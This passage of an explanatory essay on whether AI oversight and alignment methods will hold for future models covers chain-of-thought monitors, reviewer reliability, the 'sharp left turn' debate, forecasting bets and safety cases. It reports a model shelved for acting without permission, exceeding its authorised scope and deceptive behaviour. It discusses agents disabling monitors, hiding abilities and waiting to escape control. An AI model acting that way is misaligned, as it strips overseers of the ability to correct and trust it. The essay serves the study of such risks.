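OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitor that raised the flags relied on reading the model's reasoning, some of the apparent improvement could come from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. Suppose it caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's. Half as many flags would then mean misbehaviour fell by only a third. OpenAI's alignment tests also favoured Astra.

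A fall in monitorability also affects the first problem this section described, because researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by looking for mentions of tests in a model's reasoning. If models write down less of their thinking, those mentions will become rarer even if models recognise tests just as often.

One early sign that a trend may break is that a model can control its reasoning when researchers ask it to, even if it doesn't do so unprompted. Another is that monitorability falls when researchers compare models at the same output length. Most of the bad news about Astra comes from adversarial tests like these, and OpenAI stresses that the tests don't show the model evading monitors of its own accord. The tests do show that a monitor's success now depends partly on the model not trying to defeat it.

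Anyone extrapolating a technique that relies on readable reasoning should stop at the next change of architecture or training method and measure again. Developers choose these changes months in advance, so asking them about their plans may be more informative than adding points to the curve.

### When systems outgrow their judges

Oversight can become inadequate even if the overseer doesn't get any worse. Suppose a reviewer approves every correct answer and 1% of incorrect ones, and a system submits attempts until the reviewer approves one.

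| Share of attempts that are correct | Share of approved answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

The reviewer is equally careful in all three cases. On harder tasks, correct attempts are rarer, so more of the approved answers are wrong. To keep 96% of approved answers correct in the last row, the reviewer could approve only about 0.004% of incorrect attempts, 250 times fewer than before. Training the system on the reviewer's approval would make this worse, for the same reason as with the party plans.

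Most of the direct evidence on this problem comes from the earlier results on weak supervision, where larger students recovered less of the gap on chess puzzles. OpenAI's results on monitoring are more hopeful. When monitors of different strengths judged the same GPT-5 Thinking model, stronger monitors generally did better, and monitors that could reason did better when they reasoned for longer. A developer may therefore be able to keep up for a while by spending more on each check.

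However, when OpenAI monitored its o4-mini model, monitoring improved faster with extra effort if the monitor could read the model's reasoning. With a model like Astra, whose reasoning reveals less, the same effort might help less. OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done something "sketchy". Monitors learned more from the reasoning behind the replies than from the replies alone, which suggests the models were not very forthcoming with the person asking.

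People disagree about whether assistance of this kind can keep up. Shah and colleagues' plan relies on AI systems that point out flaws in each other's work. The argument for it is that checking an answer is usually easier than finding one, and that better critics will help human judges make fewer errors. Yudkowsky replied to this argument in 2022 that checking is reliable only if the check has no flaws, because a powerful enough search will find any that remain. In the table, better critics would reduce the 1% and harder tasks would reduce the share of correct attempts, so the outcome depends on which falls faster.

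Developers can watch for this failure by giving a sample of approved work a much longer second review. If the second review overturns more approvals with each generation of models, the ordinary review is becoming less reliable. Planting errors in the work, which Canale suggested for checking judges, would give a similar measure. Another sign would be approval rising while results that don't depend on the reviewer, such as the number of faults that appear in software months later, stay the same.

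A trend in approval should extend only to tasks whose results somebody can eventually check in another way. A developer may have excellent data on short programs with tests but nothing comparable on research plans. Pooling the two kinds of task would make the forecast for research plans look far better supported than it is.

### When systems get new options

If no test gives a system a way to avoid correction, a thousand tests are no better than ten at distinguishing an obedient system from one that would avoid correction if it could. The learner that had never tricked its user illustrates the same limitation, as does an employee who has never stolen from a safe they had no access to.

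Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, think this is how safety methods will fail. Yudkowsky made the case in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons for pessimism published in June 2022. Soares followed a month later with an essay that called the event a "sharp left turn". Their argument starts from a difference between beliefs and goals. A system with a wrong belief about chemistry makes wrong predictions, and training corrects the belief. The same correction works in every field, so a system that becomes good at reasoning in some fields may soon be good at it in many others.

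Nothing corrects goals in the same way. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour on the training tasks, so training can't select between them. When the system's abilities spread to new fields, it gains options it never had in training, and those goals start to lead to different actions. Capabilities would then have generalised further than alignment.

Their main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving descendants, but it made them like sweet food and sex rather than want descendants. In the ancestral environment, the difference hardly mattered. Once people were clever enough to change their surroundings, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception.

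Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect testing to reveal the problem in time. A system can't choose to overpower its operators until it is able to, and by then a failed test would be a catastrophe. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers can experiment only before a system is able to overpower people, but their methods have to work after that, with no second attempt. Soares also expected capabilities to leap forward at about the time that alignment failed, which would leave very little time between the two stages.

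### Why others expect earlier warnings

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list later in June 2022. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but thought Yudkowsky often went from this to claiming that people can't learn anything from experiments before then. Christiano argued that researchers can create small versions of alignment failures and find out which methods fix them. Nothing forces institutions to solve the problem before they go ahead, and he thought this adds more to the institutional difficulty than to the scientific one.

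He also found natural selection a weak analogy, because people can shape training deliberately, and preferred the analogy of animal breeding. He thought that if people had been bred for friendliness, with the smartest friendly people of each generation running the programme carefully, they would plausibly stay friendly until far beyond current human abilities. Quintin Pope, another critic, argued in 2023 that human abilities rose suddenly because people began to pass on what they learned through culture, whereas earlier generations had lost most of it at death. He argued that AI training doesn't share this cause.

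Christiano also doubted that a system could hide its abilities until it was ready. Training constantly selects for impressive results, so a system that held back would lose out to one that didn't. Before any system can do something world-changing, an earlier one should have done something slightly less impressive. DeepMind's plan depends on a similar assumption, that of approximate continuity.

Others proposed relying on that gradualness and deploying systems in stages, with slightly higher stakes and more autonomy each time. Yudkowsky asked what anyone could achieve this way before a less careful company built a dangerous system. Another difficulty is that some abilities develop less smoothly than others. A network can memorise a times table one entry at a time, but if it finds a general method for multiplication, it may start getting nearly every product right.

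The part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about goals seems hard to dismiss, since good behaviour in a restricted setting fits many explanations. Their case for suddenness is weaker because it relies heavily on a single analogy. But an agent's options can still expand suddenly when its capability grows gradually. For example, its skill at computer security can improve smoothly until it is good enough to turn off its monitor. People would get a warning if earlier agents had tried this and failed, but not if those agents had seen that they would fail and didn't try.

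On Christiano's view, weaker systems should make clumsy attempts that people catch, problems should grow roughly in step with the systems' freedom, and fixes should mostly carry over when that freedom increases a little. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept some early trouble, but they would expect fixes to remove the symptoms that developers test for. Alignment scores would then look good, and perhaps improve every year, until a broad gain in capability came with a kind of failure nobody has survived before. A long run of good scores therefore does little to show which view is right. Testing whether a fix still works after the system gets a new tool or a longer task is more informative.

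### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before it had finished, but it was also more likely to continue without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

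Weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within scope. Extrapolating linearly from those two models would have predicted a further improvement. The case shows that a newer, more capable model can be worse aligned than its predecessor, even within one product line and right after a version that improved. It doesn't establish that alignment is getting worse, since it concerns one model and the press reports give no failure rates.

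The cause is also unknown. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the root cause, keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. This suggests that the company blames the training that came after the base model and thinks it can fix the problem. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. If that explains the behaviour, the model may simply have the wrong balance between the two, which developers can adjust.

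The decision also affects trends fitted to released models, because the public series leaves out any models the developer withheld for failing its tests. Suppose five successive models have failure rates of 10%, 6%, 14%, 5% and 12%, and the developer releases those at or below 10%. Outsiders see 10%, 6% and 5%, which looks like steady progress. A forecaster should ask for results on unreleased models, or at least treat the public trend as optimistic.

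Both sides of the argument about warnings can explain this case. OpenAI's own tests found the problem before release, as Christiano would expect. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the tests found it because this model wasn't yet capable enough to conceal it. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which agents exceeded their authorised scope, and these are ambiguous in the same way.

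A claim that a technique will scale should list what the system was able to do during testing, including which tools it could use, how long it worked alone and whether it could affect its own oversight. The evidence doesn't extend to options the system didn't have, however many tests it passed. Developers can extend the evidence by adding one permission at a time, keeping each one easy to withdraw, and testing again before they add another. The trend may be breaking if violations jump after a new permission or a problem that had been fixed returns.

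This procedure gets harder for the options that matter most. Nobody can safely give a system a real chance to escape control to see whether it does. Researchers can offer a fake chance instead, but the result is informative only if the system believes the chance is real, and better systems are likely to be better at spotting a fake. They can also offer a real chance with low stakes, such as control of a small budget. But handling £100 honestly doesn't show what a system would do with more at stake, because a system waiting for a better opportunity would also handle the £100 honestly.

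## Turning disagreement into predictions that can be checked

Two people can accept every result so far and still disagree about whether a control technique will work on the next model. Both can usually explain past events, such as the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, so discussing them again rarely changes anyone's mind. They may make more progress by finding something they can observe soon and about which their predictions differ. The procedure has five steps.

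1. Locate the dispute. The two people may disagree about present facts, about which kind of progress to assume, about the rule for extrapolating, or about how much risk is acceptable.
2. Find the nearest observation on which they differ. A modest difference next month is often worth more than a large one in ten years.
3. Write resolution criteria, the rules for deciding which result has occurred, precisely enough for a stranger to apply them.
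4. State in advance how far each possible result would move each person.
5. Record the outcome beside the forecasts, and start again from the revised beliefs.

### Locating the dispute

A dispute about present facts would end if both sides trusted the same measurement of an existing system. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent part of 2026 inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, according to the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. This dispute is about what has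 already happened at one company, but outsiders can't settle it because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports.

Two people who agree on the facts but still disagree can look for the reason by each describing the next model they have in mind. If one describes a longer training run and the other describes agents that work unsupervised for a week, they are assuming different kinds of progress. If they describe the same model but make different forecasts, they disagree about how to extrapolate. If they give the same probability of failure but only one would release the model, they disagree about acceptable risk, which no experiment can settle.

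Yudkowsky's disagreement with Christiano's research agenda is a good case for practising this. In 2018 he named two critical points, but admitted he was partly guessing at Christiano's view.

One disagreement was over whether training gives people what they trained for. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the standard training procedure, to produce systems that fit people's labelled examples most of the time but have "weird squiggles", ordinary-looking inputs that produce behaviour nobody intended. He thought a powerful search would find them, and he didn't think any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. He took Christiano to believe that more computing power and some months of tinkering would be enough to remove them.

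The other was corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it. Yudkowsky thought corrigibility probably has a core that is simpler than human values as a whole. But he doubted that training on labelled examples would find that core, because he thought almost any way of thinking leads away from deference as it becomes more capable. He compared the task to building a superintelligence that sincerely believes 51 is a prime number (it is 3 × 17). Such a mind may be possible, but everything else it learns about arithmetic will count against the belief.

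The point about squiggles is partly factual, because existing networks have inputs like this and researchers can count how many a fixed search finds. The remaining dispute is about whether that count falls towards zero as computing power grows, which requires extrapolation. The point about corrigibility depends almost entirely on extrapolation, since developers can already train models to defer in ordinary situations and nobody has a superintelligence to test.

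Christiano also estimated a more than one-in-three chance that alignment belongs to the class of tasks that scale well, and understood Yudkowsky to be more than 90% sure that it doesn't. These estimates are closer together than the tone of the exchange suggests. More importantly, Christiano said this was not a crux for their larger dispute. If he were completely convinced that alignment would need constant repair, he would want institutions that could keep up the repairs, and he would still be far from MIRI's public position. An experiment that settled the point might therefore leave both men's recommendations unchanged. Before anyone designs such a test, it is worth asking both of them what they would do differently if they lost the argument.

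### Writing down what would count

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky gave the example of generative adversarial networks, image generators trained against a second network that tries to spot their fakes. He said that if Christiano were right, such networks would have worked more or less at the first attempt. Christiano replied that they had, since their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, by his own account had one running the night he thought of it. Christiano added that the point didn't feel very important to his broader position. Neither had said beforehand what the history of these networks would show, so checking it didn't resolve their disagreement.

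A forecast can also be too vague to check. Mother Jones quotes Christiano, who by November 2026 was on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. This is clear enough as a warning, but it can't be scored as a forecast, because "reasonable" could mean 5% or 40%, and six months without either event would be consistent with both probabilities.

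A numerical forecast can fail to settle a disagreement if the two sides would count differently. In December 2022 Christiano predicted that AI companies would put 5–50% of their investment into alignment, while Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture predicted 1–5%. The ranges hardly overlap, but Christiano expected Alfour to say that much of the spending wasn't real alignment work, and Alfour agreed that this was the issue. They would have needed to agree on a list of what counts as alignment work before checking how much companies spent on it.

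In the same conversation, Christiano described a laboratory test in which an overseer corrects an AI whenever it cheats, but a sufficiently capable AI could disable the overseer. He would find it very persuasive evidence of danger if the AI behaved well at every level of capability until it could disable the overseer, and then did so without any earlier failed attempts. This result would bear directly on the dispute about sudden failure, and researchers can look for it without waiting for a catastrophe. Alfour doubted that laboratory results would persuade companies to slow down, which is a separate prediction that can also be checked.

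Stating updates in advance has the further advantage that other people can check them for consistency. Let $p$ be someone's present confidence in a claim and $q$ the probability they give to some result. If their confidence would become $p_1$ after that result and $p_0$ without it, then

$$p = q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0$$

Someone who is 60% confident in a claim and says that either result of a test would raise their confidence has made a mistake. If they expect to be more confident after the test, they should be more confident now.

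### Three forecasts from one table

Forecasts of time horizons show how much can depend on the rule of extrapolation when everyone uses the same data. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a given success rate. METR estimates how long experts take on each task, has the model attempt them all, and fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

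$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, since $P(h) = 1/2$, and $b$ determines how sharply success falls with task length. If $b = 1$, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

In January 2026 METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. It also reported the doubling time of the best models' horizon over three periods. A forecaster can estimate the horizon one year after Opus 4.5 by multiplying 320 minutes by $2^{365/T}$, where $T$ is the doubling time in days.

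| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast from 320 minutes | Forecast from 170 to 729 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6× | 19 hours | 10–44 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9× | 37 hours | 20–84 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17.4× | 93 hours | 49–211 hours |

The choice of period changes the answer almost fivefold. Uncertainty about Opus 4.5's starting point matters nearly as much, because the slowest trend from the top of its interval gives 44 hours and the fastest trend from the bottom gives 49.

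Both choices are defensible. The long period includes more models and so depends less on any one of them, while the short period better reflects a change in how developers train models, if there was one. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* acknowledges that recent growth has been fast but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. This prediction is helpful because it gives a mechanism and a date.

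The time-horizon scale itself is another reason for caution. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's January tests put GPT-4o, a model from 2024, at about 6 minutes, so the fastest trend includes a period when small improvements in AI produced large increases in time horizon.

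Someone could have recorded a forecast from any row of the table, and Ajeya Cotra recorded one in January 2026. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and that she raised this to a median of 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

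### Above sixteen hours

All three forecasts in the table are of time horizons longer than METR's tests could measure. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model's fitted success rate crosses 50%. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than any of them, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate a lot. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those, with estimated times for the rest. In a note from March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in task lengths might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

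An earlier reading was unlikely to separate the trends. The fastest trend reaches 16 hours about 140 days after Opus 4.5, when the slowest predicts just under 9. Those predictions differ by a factor of 1.8, but the top of Opus 4.5's interval was already 2.3 times its central estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 allowed an even earlier test, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, when the three trends predicted about 7, 8 and 10 hours. METR's estimate of about 12 hours seems to favour the fastest trend, but its interval, which Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours, contains all three predictions.

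METR has since added longer tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The doubling time is about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Astra came out a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. For that date, the January trends predicted about 14, 24 and 49 hours. If a work week is 40 hours, the result lies between the two faster trends and at the top of Cotra's range. The slowest trend looks wrong. The predicted slowdown had not appeared either, though that prediction runs until the end of 2027.

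I would not treat this as a clean resolution, because the new tasks differ from the old ones and the times humans need to complete them are still mostly estimates. METR's January update raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, mainly because the tasks changed and results vary randomly between runs, though METR had also switched testing software. Forecasters who want to compare results across such a change should ask for the old models' scores on the new tasks.

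Predictions about time horizons should also specify which tasks they cover. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limits, puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than for software. In the November tests, results were much weaker on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. This may be the more relevant result for plans that rely on AI to do alignment research.

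OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on real research work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for running models. Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that the 80% time horizon on this work is about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, while a forecast from benchmark scores would be 33 times longer. Part of the difference comes from how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam says an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, which would reduce the gap to a factor of about three.

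The growth rate is harder to establish. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so by that measure their time horizon more than doubled in seven months. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds much slower growth from June to October than the benchmark forecasts predicted. A prediction about time horizons therefore has to specify the tasks, the success rate and whose working time is used to measure task length, or both sides will be able to claim that the result supports them.

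### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had been trying since 2021 to find a prediction that would separate their views on how suddenly AI will improve. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Christiano thought there was less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky thought the chance was more than 16%. An existing challenge also required developers to publish the system's code beforehand. Yudkowsky objected that this condition could make the prediction fail even if an AI was able to win gold, so they bet on whether an AI would have the ability.

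In February 2022 Christiano wrote that if he lost the bet, he would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, from 30% to perhaps 50%. With the formula above and an 8% chance of losing, winning should have lowered it only to about 28%. When a bet is on an unlikely event, the expected result typically changes the probability very little, and the bet is valuable mainly because of the small chance of a surprise.

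The surprising result came in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Neither model solved the hardest problem, which Christiano had separately given an AI a less than 4% chance of solving. Yudkowsky had given the gold medal at least twice the probability that Christiano had, which in information theory earns him one bit of credit. Christiano had agreed in advance to award that one bit, and remarked that progress by such bets is slow.

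The bet did little to resolve the larger dispute about the future of civilisation. Neither forecaster had called the gold medal likely, and their probabilities differed only by a factor of two, so the result could only slightly favour one view over the other. Gold came earlier than Christiano expected, but someone who believes in gradual progress could fairly point out that Google DeepMind's systems had come within one point of it in 2024. Solving olympiad problems also doesn't show whether a model will do what its users want.

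### Two groups that hardly moved

A larger study, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in March 2024, brought together 22 people with very different views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven who were concerned were experts in the field. Most of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. For eight weeks they read each other's arguments, discussed them, and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates.

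| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Although they had tried hard to find a decisive observation, on average they expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point.

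This result suggests that the procedure is better suited to smaller questions that can be tested soon. The groups disagreed about an event up to 77 years away, and few things that happen by 2030 bear strongly on it. When the institute asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or in wellbeing, the concerned group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of the original gap therefore seems to concern how soon and how completely things might go wrong. A single test can change people's forecasts more on a much smaller question, such as whether a named technique will work on next year's model.

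### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI research by AI could lead to superintelligence within a few years. So much detail makes the scenario very unlikely to be exactly right, but it gives readers many predictions to check. In early 2026, the project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, progress that takes 24 months in the scenario would take about 37.

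By November the grades differed more widely. Naam calculates that the original scenario overstates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges from METR's study of Anthropic that the acceleration of research is several months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo, quoted by Mother Jones, now thinks the intelligence explosion will come in 2027 "after all".

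These grades can all be right because they apply to different predictions, one about how long a task an agent can finish and the other about how fast a company's models improve on well-specified tests. A hundredfold error is fewer than seven doublings, so if the length of real tasks that agents can finish doubled every 3.6 months, the scenario would be about two years early. If it doubles much more slowly, the scenario could be off by a decade. OpenAI has published two rounds of data on its agents' success on real tasks, so the growth in that success is one of the better available observations for narrowing the dispute.

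Two of Kokotajlo's best-known critics, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, have already helped narrow the disagreement. Their *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with Kokotajlo and his co-authors on the scenario. Both groups agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a much stronger general AI, that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon, and that alignment was still unsolved. They also agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably soon reach their limits.

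If both groups expected high benchmark scores, another record score can't settle the argument between them. Kapoor told reporters in November 2026 that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. A bet on when METR's staff will start using model-designed evaluations would probably distinguish the groups' views better than any number of mathematics problems. The staff would need to judge the evaluations without knowing which ones people had designed.

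### Making a forecast into a condition

A developer has to decide what to do before a bet is settled and people learn who was right. Safety cases connect predictions to these decisions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to companies deciding whether to develop or deploy an AI system. Development includes training and fine-tuning, so a company might have to make its case before a training run as well as before a release.

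A case that holds "in a given context" for one model with one set of tools doesn't cover that model's successor. To extend it, the developer has to write the extrapolation down as an assumption, such as "reviewers will still catch most serious errors when tasks are twice as long". The developer can then turn the assumption into a condition for continuing by adding a measurement, a limit and an action. For example, it might go ahead as long as a longer second review overturns fewer than 8% of approvals, and otherwise return to approving the agent's actions one at a time.

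In September 2026, OpenAI repeated a proposal from its policy blueprint to require AI labs to track and publicly report indicators of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. OpenAI's figures on agents' success are such indicators. Reporting an indicator doesn't commit a company to act on it. The indicator becomes part of a safety case when the company also states the value at which the safety argument no longer holds and what it will do then.

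Even when a threshold has a stated value, people can disagree about whether it has been crossed. Naam writes that Anthropic expected to soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles its pace of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading its report that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". METR's range for the overall acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times, with a doubling in the middle. A rule that takes effect when the top of the range passes the threshold would already have applied, but one that waits for the bottom to pass it would not. Choosing between these rules means deciding how much risk is acceptable, so people should choose before they see the range.

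### Two researchers and the next model

In this invented example, Ines and Karl work for a company that trains its models with human feedback, and they disagree about whether human feedback will be enough for the next one. They will count it as enough if a thorough audit six months after release finds serious errors in less than 2% of the work that reviewers approved. Ines is 80% confident that it will be enough, and Karl is 30% confident.

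Ines and Karl agree that reviewers now approve most answers and that a second review with ten times as much time overturns 5% of the approvals. They also agree to assume ten times as much effective compute and tasks twice as long. They disagree about how to extrapolate from there. Ines expects that reviewers with AI assistance will still be able to check the answers, while Karl expects the answers to become too hard for them to check.

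An early version of the model will exist in a month. They will fix a list of tasks today, then randomly sample 400 of the model's approved answers to those tasks and give each to three reviewers for the longer check. An approval counts as overturned if at least two of the three find a serious error. With 400 answers, a measured rate of 8% is accurate to within about 3 percentage points, which is good enough for the categories below. Both write down their forecasts and how they would respond.

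| Second review overturns (invented figures) | Ines's forecast | Karl's forecast | Ines's confidence afterwards (now 80%) | Karl's confidence afterwards (now 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8% of approvals | 62% | 32% | 90% | 56% |
| More than 8%, up to 15% | 27% | 30% | 74% | 30% |
| More than 15% | 11% | 38% | 36% | 8% |

The entries are consistent, because each person's possible later confidence levels, weighted by their own forecast, average to their current confidence. Both expect the test to reduce the gap between them from 50 points to about 35. A low rate would give Ines roughly one bit of credit, as much as Yudkowsky got from the olympiad, and a high rate would give Karl nearly two. A middling rate would hardly favor either of them, so they would do better to plan another test than to argue over who came closer.

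They also record that Ines would release the model at 85% confidence and Karl only at 95%. If the rate turned out to be low, she would be ready to release it and he would not. Even if later tests raised Karl's confidence to her 90%, he would still want to wait, and they would have to take that disagreement to whoever decides how much risk the company may run.
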